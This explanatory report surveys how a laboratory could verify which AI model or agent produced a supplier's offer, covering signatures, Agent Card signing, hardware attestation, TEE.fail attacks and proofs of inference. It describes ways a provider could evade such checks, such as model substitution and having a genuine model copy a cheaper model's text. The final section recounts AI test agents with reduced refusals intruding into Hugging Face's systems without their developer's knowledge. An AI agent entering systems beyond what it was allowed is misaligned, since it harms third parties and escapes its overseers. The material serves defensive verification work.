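A developer can make its model easier to identify by deliberately adding a mark to it or its output. Some watermarks slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that a detector with the right key can recognise. A developer can also train the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. RAFP instead looks for responses that the model already gives.

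The developer has to add a watermark before releasing the model or deploying it as a service. Shao and colleagues note that watermarking can require extra training, can reduce the model's performance, and can't protect copies already in circulation. The laboratory can't add a watermark to the supplier's model. Even if the model's developer had added one, the laboratory would need the key, the secret prompt or a detection service to detect it.

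Some planted marks last better than others. In Tsai and colleagues' tests, one method's secret replies worked every time on the original models but only 50 to 68 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports a mark that could still be detected every time on three small models after fine-tuning and paraphrasing. A planted mark may therefore last much longer than a natural fingerprint, but only if the developer chooses to plant one and lets others check it.

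## What does a cryptographic identity prove about an agent?

Every method so far infers an agent's identity from how it writes or acts, which always leaves some doubt. A cooperative supplier can have its agent digitally sign the offer, and the laboratory's software can check the signature almost instantly with practically no chance of error. But a valid signature only links the offer to a cryptographic key, and the laboratory still has to find out who holds that key.

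### One signed offer

Suppose the supplier is Northfield Reagents, the fictional company from the earlier Agent Card. Northfield generates a pair of keys, which are large numbers linked by a mathematical relation. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. The exchange then goes like this:

1. Northfield's software uses a hash function to reduce the offer to a short number, called a digest. Changing a single character of the offer produces a completely different digest.
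2. The software computes a signature from the digest and the private key. It sends the signature with the offer and the address of the public key.
3. The laboratory downloads the public key.
4. It computes the digest of the offer it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
5. It decides whether to trust whoever vouches that the key is Northfield's.

In RSA, a common signature method, signing and checking are one calculation each. With toy numbers, let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key 7. If the offer's digest is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, and the laboratory reverses the calculation with the public key:

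$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16, \qquad 16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

The result matches the digest. If someone had changed the offer on the way, making its digest 5, the result would not match. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

The calculation can't show whose key it is. An impostor could generate its own keys, call itself Northfield and produce valid signatures. On the web, certificate authorities usually connect keys to names by signing certificates, which are statements that a key belongs to a name. When the laboratory downloads Northfield's public key over an encrypted connection, its software checks the certificate of Northfield's domain. The authority vouches for the domain, and whoever controls the domain vouches for the key that signed the offer. Often the authority has checked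 only that the applicant controls the domain. The laboratory has to establish in some other way, perhaps from an old invoice, that the domain belongs to a company that sells reagents.

If all of this succeeds, the laboratory knows that someone with access to Northfield's private key signed this exact offer. It doesn't know which model wrote the offer, because the signing program would sign text by Claude, GPT or a sales clerk in the same way. If the offer names Claude Opus 5.5 as its author, the signature proves only that the keyholder made this claim, and Northfield would find it hard to deny having made it.

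### Signed Agent Cards

Version 1.0 of A2A appeared in March 2026 and supports signed Agent Cards. The Agentic AI Foundation describes it as the first stable specification. Cards have had a signature field since version 0.3, but Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0*, a guide on the foundation's website, that version 1.0 settled exactly how to produce and check the signatures.

One difficulty is that programs can write the same card in different ways. These two versions mean the same thing but have different digests:

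- `{"version": "1.0.0", "name": "Quotation Agent"}`
- `{"name":"Quotation Agent","version":"1.0.0"}`

Before signing the card, Northfield's software therefore converts it to a canonical form, with sorted fields and no unnecessary spaces. The laboratory's software makes the same conversion before checking the signature.

The signature's header names the algorithm and the key, and can also give an address for downloading the key. Relying on that address is risky because a forger can sign a false card and supply the address of a matching key. The laboratory should accept keys only from addresses it already associates with Northfield, or keep its own list of trusted keys. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, also recommends a fixed list of accepted algorithms, so that an attacker can't trick the software into using the wrong one.

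Signing protects against shadowing. Ghumare describes shadowing as an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address where customers send messages. An encrypted connection protects the card while it travels from Northfield's server, and the signature also protects it after a registry or another company has stored it and passed it on.

Both signing and checking are optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* summarises the specification as saying that operators may sign their cards and clients should verify any signatures they find. An attacker could fool a client that does only this by changing the address in a card and deleting the signature. AG2 rejects every unsigned card once a programmer turns on checking, so the laboratory would also turn away honest suppliers that don't sign. It could instead require signatures only from suppliers that have signed before.

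A failed check may have an innocent cause. In AG2, an altered card, an unknown key and an unaccepted algorithm all produce the same error message, so if Northfield changed keys carelessly, the result would look like forgery. Northfield can avoid this by signing with both the old and the new key for a while, since one valid signature is enough.

Ghumare writes that a signature protects the card's integrity, and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. This is more accurate than the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, which advertises signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". The signature also covers only the card, not the offer that arrives later. The laboratory can connect the offer to the card only because it contacted the agent at the address the card gives.

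### Signed web requests

Northfield's agent can sign the requests it sends to the laboratory's ordering portal. HTTP Message Signatures, a finished internet standard from 2024, defines how to sign parts of a web request. The Web Bot Auth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is adapting it for bots and agents. The group's main document, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is still an Internet-Draft. It became a working-group draft on 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

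A signed request contains the signature, a list of the parts it covers, an expiry time, a key identifier and a web address. The portal downloads the public keys from that address and uses the one that matches the identifier. The address serves as the agent's identity, so Northfield can replace its keys and still be recognized by the laboratory.

The portal has to record which address each key came from. Otherwise, an impostor could publish a key at its own address and send an ordinary signed request, which would lead the portal to store the key. The impostor could then sign another request with the same key but give Northfield's address. If the portal searched its stored keys by identifier alone, it would accept the signature and attribute the request to Northfield. Northfield could neither detect nor stop this, because the portal would never contact its server.

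A valid signature may also cover only the name of the site the agent is visiting and the address of the agent's keys. Anyone who obtained such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of at most 24 hours. The signature protects the body of the request, which would contain the quotation, only if the agent also signs a digest of it. A laboratory that wants proof of the 12 per cent discount should refuse requests without a signed digest and ask the agent to sign again. It can also ask for a one-time number in the signature to detect reuse.

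Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since most web requests have none. Signing seems rare among the tools that agents connect to. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, which found that 99.4 per cent had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif works for a security company and proposes remedies in the same document, so an independent count would be more convincing.

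### Other ways to vouch for a key

Northfield could also tie its key to a decentralised identifier (DID), a name that leads to a document listing its controller's public keys. Some DIDs lead to a file on an ordinary domain and are as trustworthy as that domain. Others encode the key itself, and nobody vouches for them. A DID can show the laboratory that it is dealing with the same party as last month, but not that the party is Northfield.

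A verifiable credential, which is an issuer's signed statement about a subject, can add this information. For example, a chamber of commerce could sign a statement that the holder of a certain key is the registered company Northfield Reagents. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised both DIDs and verifiable credentials, but the laboratory still has to choose which issuers to trust.

Northfield may not want to show every customer the same information. Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), in *SD Agent*, propose an Agent Card that reveals only selected fields. Their proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which no working group had adopted, and the February version had an expiry date of 1 September 2026. A registry issues the card. For each field that the agent may hide, it generates a random number called a salt and computes

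$$d = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{encode}[\text{salt},\ \text{field name},\ \text{value}]\big)$$

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The registry signs the list of digests. When the agent wants to reveal a field, it sends the salt and the value, and the recipient recalculates the digest. Without the salt, the laboratory could work out a hidden provider by computing the digest for every supplier it knows and looking for a match. The card also contains the agent's public key, and the agent signs a fresh message to prove that it holds the private key and hasn't merely copied the card.

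Two customers could link different presentations of one card by comparing the agent's identifier, name and key, which are always visible. Nandakumar and Jennings claim that recipients can't link presentations, but that can't be right for the card they describe. The agent can also hide its provider, the field the laboratory most wants to see, so the laboratory would have to make disclosing it a condition of doing business.

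### The principal and the limits of its permission

A signature from Northfield's agent doesn't show that Northfield allowed it to give a 12 per cent discount. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would. These extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons, with separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation that connects them. Northfield's sales manager, as the user, could authorise the agent to offer discounts of up to 15 per cent until Friday, and the laboratory could reject an offer of 20 per cent. The sales manager's identity provider vouches for the manager's identity.

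The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, reached a similar view in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). It recommends that agents act under delegated authority that names both the agent and the user, rather than logging in as the user. It considers existing standards adequate for many agents that work inside one organisation, but finds gaps in them when agents work across organisations, as Northfield's does. Sharif also distinguishes an agent from its principal and from the authority that issues its credential. His document is also an individual Internet-Draft, and it defines a framework rather than a protocol.

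Chan and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, come closest to the laboratory's question about the model. They propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier linked to information about the system. This could include safety certifications, past incidents and whom to contact if the system malfunctions. They consider such IDs most useful where systems can have large effects, for example by making payments. In the implementation they explore, the organisation that deploys the system would provide the ID, so somebody else would still have to check any information it gives about the model.

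The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to software and AI agents, and asked for comments. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate such methods, not a new credential, and concentrates on agents that companies use themselves. The project would help Northfield control its own agent more than it would help the laboratory assess a stranger's.

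### Registries

A2A has no standard registry, as Ghumare points out, so the laboratory can't look up Northfield's agent in one authoritative place. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an individual draft related to Web Bot Auth, defines a card on which operators give an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The draft would also create an official registry of the fields permitted on the card, but not one of agents.

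*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a much larger system modelled on domain names. A governing body would set the rules, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would enrol agents. A registrar would ask an agent to prove that it has access to a security chip with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. Each chip could support only one identity within a registry. Agents without such hardware could enrol at a lower level of trust.

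This is an individual, experimental Internet-Draft that expires on 24 November 2026. Its shared registry can't open until someone sets up the governing body, but any domain owner could already issue identities under their domain's name. Drake works for 1id.com, which the draft uses as an example of such an issuer.

| Scheme | Whom or what it identifies | Is the model included? | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
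| Signed Agent Card | The holder of a key, and the operator if the card names one | Only if the operator mentions it | The domain or a list of trusted keys |
| Web Bot Auth (draft) | The web address that publishes the key | No | Whoever controls the address |
| Nandakumar and Jennings (draft) | An agent, and optionally its provider | No separate field | A registry |
| Drake (draft) | An agent, tied to a device where possible | Not in the permanent identity | A registrar, relying on the chip's manufacturer |
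| Sharif (draft) | An agent instance, kept separate from its principal | Not in the basic credential | An issuing authority |
| South and colleagues | The principal, the agent and its permissions | Possibly, as information about the agent | An identity provider and the principal |
| Chan and colleagues | One instance of an AI system | Yes, as linked information | The organisation that deploys it |

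### When the key is genuine but misleading

A thief who steals Northfield's private key can sign offers as convincingly as Northfield can. The Web Bot Auth draft has no way to revoke a key. Northfield can remove the key from its website, but the laboratory may be using a stored copy, which the draft's sample key file permits for a day. If the laboratory downloaded the key at 9:00 on Monday and Northfield removed it at 9:05, the laboratory could accept the thief's signatures until 9:00 on Tuesday. Meunier and Major mention short signature lifetimes as the only faster protection. These limit how long a copied signature works, but a thief with the key can make new ones.

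A security chip can prevent a thief from copying the key. It doesn't help if an intruder controls the computer and has the chip sign false offers, or if a prompt injection causes Northfield's own agent to write one. Some private keys are already public. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a guide to checking websites, warns about cards with signing keys taken from published examples.

Many agents may also legitimately share a key. A valid signature from ChatGPT Agent identifies OpenAI's product but not the customer who sent it to the portal. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys for agents that an operator wants to distinguish, but the operator decides whether to use them.

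An operator can also use many identities. Northfield could register a second domain for a few dollars, create another key and submit a rival bid under a different name. Nothing in Web Bot Auth prevents this, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that they designed it for honest clients that want to be recognised. Drake answers that a thousand identities would require a thousand devices. That would make mass fraud expensive, but one fraudulent order for forty cases of reagent could easily pay for a chip. Drake also accepts virtual security chips, which cloud customers can create without buying hardware, so the argument holds only if recipients treat these as weaker evidence.

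The laboratory can protect itself more simply by placing little trust in new identities. If it places only small orders with suppliers it has not dealt with before, or delays paying them, Northfield has a reason to keep its old identity. This also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A credential based on company registration would make a duplicate bid harder still, though one owner can register several companies.

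A lasting identity lets customers build up trust in an agent but also track it. Meunier and Major advise operators to avoid long-lived unique identifiers where possible, which is in tension with their aim of letting sites recognise an agent over time. They suggest that a key should represent a company or a role, not a person. Drake's identities are much more permanent, since nobody can revoke them and an agent's reputation follows it forever. The laboratory loses some privacy too, because Northfield can see from its server when the laboratory downloads the key.

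Large platforms could gain control over which agents may use the web. Web Bot Auth doesn't require such control, since anyone with a secure web address can publish a key without permission. But each site decides which signatures to accept, and many leave that decision to the company that filters their traffic. Cloudflare, one of the largest of these companies, employs Meunier, and Google employs Major. If a few companies kept the lists of approved agents, a small supplier with a valid signature could still be blocked. Drake recommends a governing body with members from many groups to prevent capture, but leaves its membership and rules for later.

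None of these measures would reveal a change of model. Northfield could replace Claude Opus 5.5 with a cheaper model tonight and sign tomorrow's offers with the same key. Every check would still succeed, because the key and the domain would be the same. A credential that named the model would not reveal the change either if the issuer had checked the model only once. The issuer could make the credential valid for an hour and check the model again before each renewal, but it would need an attestation from the computer running the model, since asking Northfield again would gain it nothing.

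## Can hardware or mathematical proof show which model answered?

The computer that runs Northfield's model could supply the missing evidence. A suitable chip can report which software and weights it holds, and a cryptographic proof can show that particular weights produced the offer. The chip's report adds little overhead to running the model, but the laboratory has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can open the machine. The proof needs no trusted hardware, but producing it with the best published systems takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model.

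### From a chip's key to one message

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and can report what it contains. Suppose Northfield runs the open model Qwen on a server with such an area. The laboratory's check would go like this:

1. The laboratory sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server hashes each component as it loads it, from the first program to the model's weights.
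3. The software creates a pair of keys for signing messages. The private key never leaves the protected area.
4. The processor signs a report containing the combined hash, the nonce and the new public key. It signs with its own key, which the manufacturer has certified.
5. The laboratory checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the nonce, and compares the combined hash with an expected value.
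6. From then on, it accepts offers signed with the key in the report.

The combined hash is called a measurement. For each component *c*<sub>i</sub> in turn, the server computes

$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\Vert\, H(c_i)\big)$$

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value therefore depends on every weight and every line of code, and on the order in which the server loads the components.

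The nonce stops Northfield from reusing last month's report, when the server may have held another model. The message key stops Northfield from presenting a genuine report from one server while sending offers generated on another.

The processor measures only the software it starts with. That software must then hash the weights correctly and use them to answer requests. A program could hash Qwen's weights but forward every request to a cheaper model elsewhere, and the chip would still correctly report that this program was running. Someone therefore has to read the code behind the expected measurement, or the laboratory has to trust the code's publisher.

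### Whose hash is it?

The laboratory can't identify a model from a hash of its weights until someone it trusts links the hash to a named model. That link must not come from Northfield. For Qwen, the laboratory can download the weights and compute the hash itself. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could sign a statement that gives the hash. This would not reveal the weights, because nobody has a practical way to reconstruct them from a hash. An outside evaluator with access to the weights could sign a second statement, so the laboratory wouldn't have to rely on the developer alone.

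A hash can't show that two models are similar. If Northfield compresses Qwen or trains it on old sales letters, the new hash has no visible relation to the old one, so each version needs its own statement. But if an unrecognised hash stays the same from month to month, the laboratory still knows that Northfield has not switched models, which an ordinary signature can't show.

Northfield may not have the weights. If its agent calls Claude through Anthropic's API, a protected area on Northfield's server can measure the harness, but it receives only text from Claude. The laboratory would also need an attestation from the computer that runs Claude.

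Companies already run models in protected environments, mainly to keep users' data private. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, processes some iPhone requests on Apple's servers. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log. Apple makes the chips, runs the servers and publishes the expected values, so a user who distrusts Apple benefits mainly because outsiders can inspect the published software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces joint research on protecting both the company's model weights and its users' data. Protecting weights and data doesn't require telling a third party such as the laboratory which model wrote a message, though the same reports could be used for that.

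In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that confidential computing slowed typical requests on Nvidia's H100 processor by a few per cent. Large models slowed by almost nothing, because most of the delay came from moving encrypted data to and from the chip. A more serious obstacle may be that some models run on other hardware. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation ties a service to particular processors and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

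### Drafts for agents

Three individual Internet-Drafts from 2026 adapt attestation to AI agents. The versions described here were due to expire on 27 August, 2 October and 7 October 2026.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) extends an existing standard format for attestation reports. Messous, who works for Huawei, adds fields for the model's identifier and hash, its training data, the agent's owner and the interfaces it may call. An agent that uses several models lists each one separately, and different companies can sign different entries. When the weights are private and the agent reaches them through a cloud service, the entry should contain an identifier that the recipient can match with a statement from the model's provider. A match would show the laboratory that Anthropic recognises the identifier, but not that Northfield's requests reached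 that model.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. One record can link a compressed model to the original and state the error in each layer, which would address the problem of their hashes being unrelated. The signature on an answer covers a nonce, a time, a sequence number, and hashes of the answer and the weights, and it can also cover a hash of the request. Like any ordinary signature, it shows only what the provider claims unless the signing key is inside a protected area. The deployment record has a place for a hardware report that could show the key is there.

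*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) combines a security chip with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The protocol is meant to let an agent prove that it runs an approved model and policy. The prototype produced a proof in about 187 milliseconds, but proving that a large language model computed an answer would take far longer. Damodaran's example of a statement to prove is much narrower, namely that the hash of the agent's configuration matches a value recorded at enrolment. Damodaran says the protocol does not detect whether someone has replaced or fine-tuned the weights after enrolment, which is the change the laboratory is worried about.

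### When the suspect owns the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they observed the memory traffic of servers with recent Intel and AMD processors and recovered secret keys from the protected areas, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a report with any measurement that will pass the laboratory's checks. The researchers also used extracted keys to undermine Nvidia's attestation of graphics processors. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, had broken similar protections on servers with an older type of memory.

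Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not meant to withstand attackers with physical access to the hardware. Nvidia's attestation for the H100 also does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

This exclusion matters little to a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers, but it matters much more to the laboratory, because the party with a reason to cheat may own the server. An attestation from a machine in Northfield's office deserves much less weight than one from a cloud company that confirms the chip is in its own building.

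### A proof that needs no special chip

To prove an answer mathematically, the provider first publishes a commitment *C* to the model's weights *W*, a short value that fixes them much as a hash does. Let *F* be the exact procedure that turns a prompt *x* and a random seed *r* into a reply *y*. For each reply, the provider proves that it knows weights for which

$$C = \text{Commit}(W) \quad\text{and}\quad y = F(W, x, r)$$

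If the proof is zero-knowledge, the laboratory learns nothing more about *W*. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the laboratory still needs a trusted party to say which model *C* belongs to.

Checking can be much cheaper than computing, because random tests expose errors. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that the product of *A* and *B* is *P*, where each has *n* rows and *n* columns. The verifier picks a random list of numbers *v* and tests whether

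$$A(Bv) = Pv$$

This test takes about 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ for computing the product in the usual way. For *n* = 5,120, that is about 1,700 times fewer. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, a wrong *P* has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Proofs of inference use a related technique called sumcheck, which lets the verifier avoid handling the full matrices, and add other techniques for steps that are not multiplications.

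Anthropic released such a system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another system from the same month. The table compares both with two others mentioned in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

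| System | Model | Speed | Size of one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | not given |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | about 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB |
| Attestable | a different model | 53 to 77 tokens per second | not given |

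FlashProve and Sable each ran on one graphics processor. FlashProve can be faster than Sable even on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The company Attestable has not published its code, so its figures are hard to check.

Once a reply is complete, a system can prove all of its tokens in a single pass through the model, as Sable does. *DiFR* repeats an older estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. That estimate is much too high because it multiplies the time for one pass by 2,000.

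FlashProve is fast because it proves requests in batches. Solberg gives the batch size as 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, so a batch takes nearly four minutes at 111 tokens per second. Checking one proof then takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor. The laboratory could wait that long, since the supplier's offer is open until the evening. The processor time is harder to accept, because FlashProve used about 72 times as much as serving the same model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

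### The model that the proof describes

A proof needs exactly defined arithmetic, but commercial services use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary between machines. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On encyclopedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original 13.7 per cent of the time. FlashProve's version of Llama differed from the original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another.

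Such differences add up over a message. If the versions disagreed independently on 6.8 per cent of tokens, a 60-token reply would match throughout only about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.932⁶⁰). Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. An honest provider therefore can't generate an offer by ordinary inference and prove it afterwards under the exact rule, but has to serve the whole-number version from the start. FlashProve also offers a looser rule that allows deviations, but passing it does not establish how the provider generated the text.

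The laboratory should also check what a proof covers. FlashProve's main benchmark verified only one generated token per request. Verifying every token made no measurable difference to the speed, so the laboratory should insist on it. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, does not cover random sampling, and treats a reply the provider has cut short as complete. Sable handled up to 16,384 tokens in Solberg's tests, and it also proves the sampling and the end of the reply.

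However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for open models. FlashProve keeps the weights secret but not the architecture. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve for Claude.

### Proving only a sample

Song proposes a method for closed models that requires less computation. The provider runs its usual floating-point software and commits to a record of every step. It must then prove steps chosen at random, and it can't control the choice. Each additional check lowers a dishonest provider's chance of escaping detection, as it does for a reseller that diverts some of its customers' requests.

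Song's standard setting uses 105 checks for each of three parts of the computation and is designed to catch errors in half the work. If half the work is wrong, the chance of passing all 105 checks is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. So many checks are used because a cheat can prepare one record after another until the selected checks miss the errors. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the cheat's chance of success is about 2⁻⁴¹.

But the standard setting lets a provider skip just under half of the work or substitute just under half of the tokens. Lowering the limit to a tenth would require 691 checks instead of 105. The system comes from one researcher's preprint and has so far produced complete proofs only for small models. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

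*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up more certainty for speed. For a model with seven billion parameters, the provider commits to all the values inside the network in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through it. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the full computation for the same model. Checking a single path may miss a small change, and each check reveals some of the weights, which makes the method awkward for a model whose weights are secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but that result comes from a single run.

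### Running the model again

Someone who has the weights can rerun the model on the same prompt. This takes less computing time than the original run, because the checker already has the whole reply and can process its tokens together, while the provider had to generate them one at a time.

With *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, the provider saves a compressed record of the model's internal values as it writes. The checker then reruns the model and compares the new values with the record. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a reply of 1,024 tokens, compared with FlashProve's 18.78 MB. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the provider and checker used different graphics processors.

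*DiFR* compares the text itself. If the provider and the checker run the same model with the same random seed, they should get nearly the same tokens. Without a shared seed, the checker can request some replies with random sampling turned off.

The two runs rarely agree exactly, because the order of additions affects rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Such a difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores a model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. A checker who allows for these differences also gives a dishonest provider some room to hide small changes.

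One remedy is to eliminate the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) controls hardware and software so tightly that repeated runs give identical results, so others can settle a dispute by rerunning the model and comparing the outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that ordinary inference software is already predictable if the checker knows enough about the original run, including the hardware, the software versions, how the work was split among processors, and how many requests the server handled together. With this information, the researchers predicted exact outputs on four types of Nvidia processor.

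The laboratory could rerun Qwen if Northfield disclosed the full prompt, but Anthropic or an evaluator with the weights would have to rerun Claude Opus 5.5.

### Passing on another system's text

A provider can have the advertised model and still answer a message with a different one. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in SVIP, an earlier scheme in which the verifier asks for evidence after receiving a reply. The provider can run the advertised model only when asked for evidence, so it doesn't need to recognise test questions. The paper proposes making the provider commit to a record of the reply before learning whether anyone will check it.

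Northfield could also deceive the laboratory by having a cheap model write the offer, then instructing Claude to repeat it word for word. An attestation or a mathematical proof would correctly confirm that Claude produced the message. Northfield would save no money, since it would pay for both models, but the laboratory would be negotiating with a system it knew nothing about.

A variant leaves out the instruction. The provider feeds the cheap model's text into the genuine model, as if the genuine model had written it, and records the internal values. These values are authentic even though the cheap model chose the words, so the checker must also test whether the genuine model would have chosen each token. Song notes that if every token passes, the provider has done nothing wrong, because some services legitimately let a small model draft text for a large one to approve. Looser rules for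 accepting tokens can let through more text that the genuine model would not have written.

Evidence about one offer therefore has to cover all of the following together:

- the exact message, or Northfield could attach the evidence to another offer
- the model, including its version and any compression
- the instructions and everything else the model read, or Northfield could use Claude as a copyist
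- the session, identified by the laboratory's nonce and the earlier messages, or Northfield could reuse an old reply

Sable requires the verifier to see all the text that the model read, including its instructions. This suits a customer who wrote the prompt. But in a negotiation, Northfield wrote the prompt, which may contain the lowest price that Northfield would accept. Song's system keeps such instructions secret but fixes them in the published commitment, along with the request, the reply, the nonce and the session's history. The laboratory would then know that the instructions had not changed, but not whether they were harmless. An auditor could read them in confidence and sign a statement about them.

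Even this leaves a gap when agents use tools. Approved instructions might tell Claude to forward a draft from another program, and that program might run a different model. Song's proof covers what the tool returned, but not where the tool got it. The laboratory would have to ask for evidence about that program too, or have the auditor confirm that Claude writes its own offers.

The methods compare as follows:

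| Method | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Cost | Can closed models use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights the signing machine holds | The chip's maker, anyone with access to the machine, the code's reviewer and whoever names the hash | A few per cent more running time | Yes, if someone trusted vouches for the hash |
| FlashProve | That the committed whole-number model chose the checked tokens | Whoever names the commitment | 72 to 94 times the usual processor time | Yes, but it reveals the architecture |
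| Sable | That the committed whole-number model produced the complete reply | Nobody, if one recomputes the commitment | 41 to 50 times the usual processor time | No, repeated proofs reveal the weights |
| Song's sampled proofs | That most of the work and most of the tokens followed the committed model | Whoever names the commitment | 450 seconds for a reply from a very small model | Yes by design, but so far tested on open models |
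| Recomputation, as in *TOPLOC* and *DiFR* | That the reply fits the named model within a tolerance | Whoever reruns the model, if not oneself | Less than the original run | Only if a party with the weights does the checking |

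## How were agents of unknown origin traced in 2026?

Signatures, attestations and proofs depend on an operator who wants others to recognise its agent. An intruder usually doesn't want that. OpenAI also found twice in 2026 that its own agents had entered other organisations' systems without its knowledge. In four cases that year, someone still identified the model or its developer, using either the developer's records or files that the attacker had failed to protect.

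### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its production systems. The company detected the intrusion and used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous system that seemed to use a harness built for security research. The company did not know which model the system used, and suggested it was either a commercial model whose restrictions the attacker had bypassed or an open model without restrictions.

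The guess about the harness was close, since the agents came from an OpenAI test of hacking ability based on the ExploitGym benchmark. Both guesses about the model were wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals for the test. Fingerprinting would have been difficult. Hugging Face could have collected reference samples from the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody outside OpenAI had samples from the unreleased model, which was responsible for most of the agents' activity.

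OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes how the two companies then made the connection:

1. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but saw no link to Hugging Face.
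2. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion.
3. Hugging Face reported that the same storage account, and the network name of an OpenAI server, had turned up in its own investigation.

OpenAI describes the matching credentials as making a common cause possible. They were not proof, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The server name was stronger evidence because it pointed to OpenAI. Hugging Face therefore had a clue to the agents' origin in its own records, though OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found it or whether it had recognised the clue's significance.

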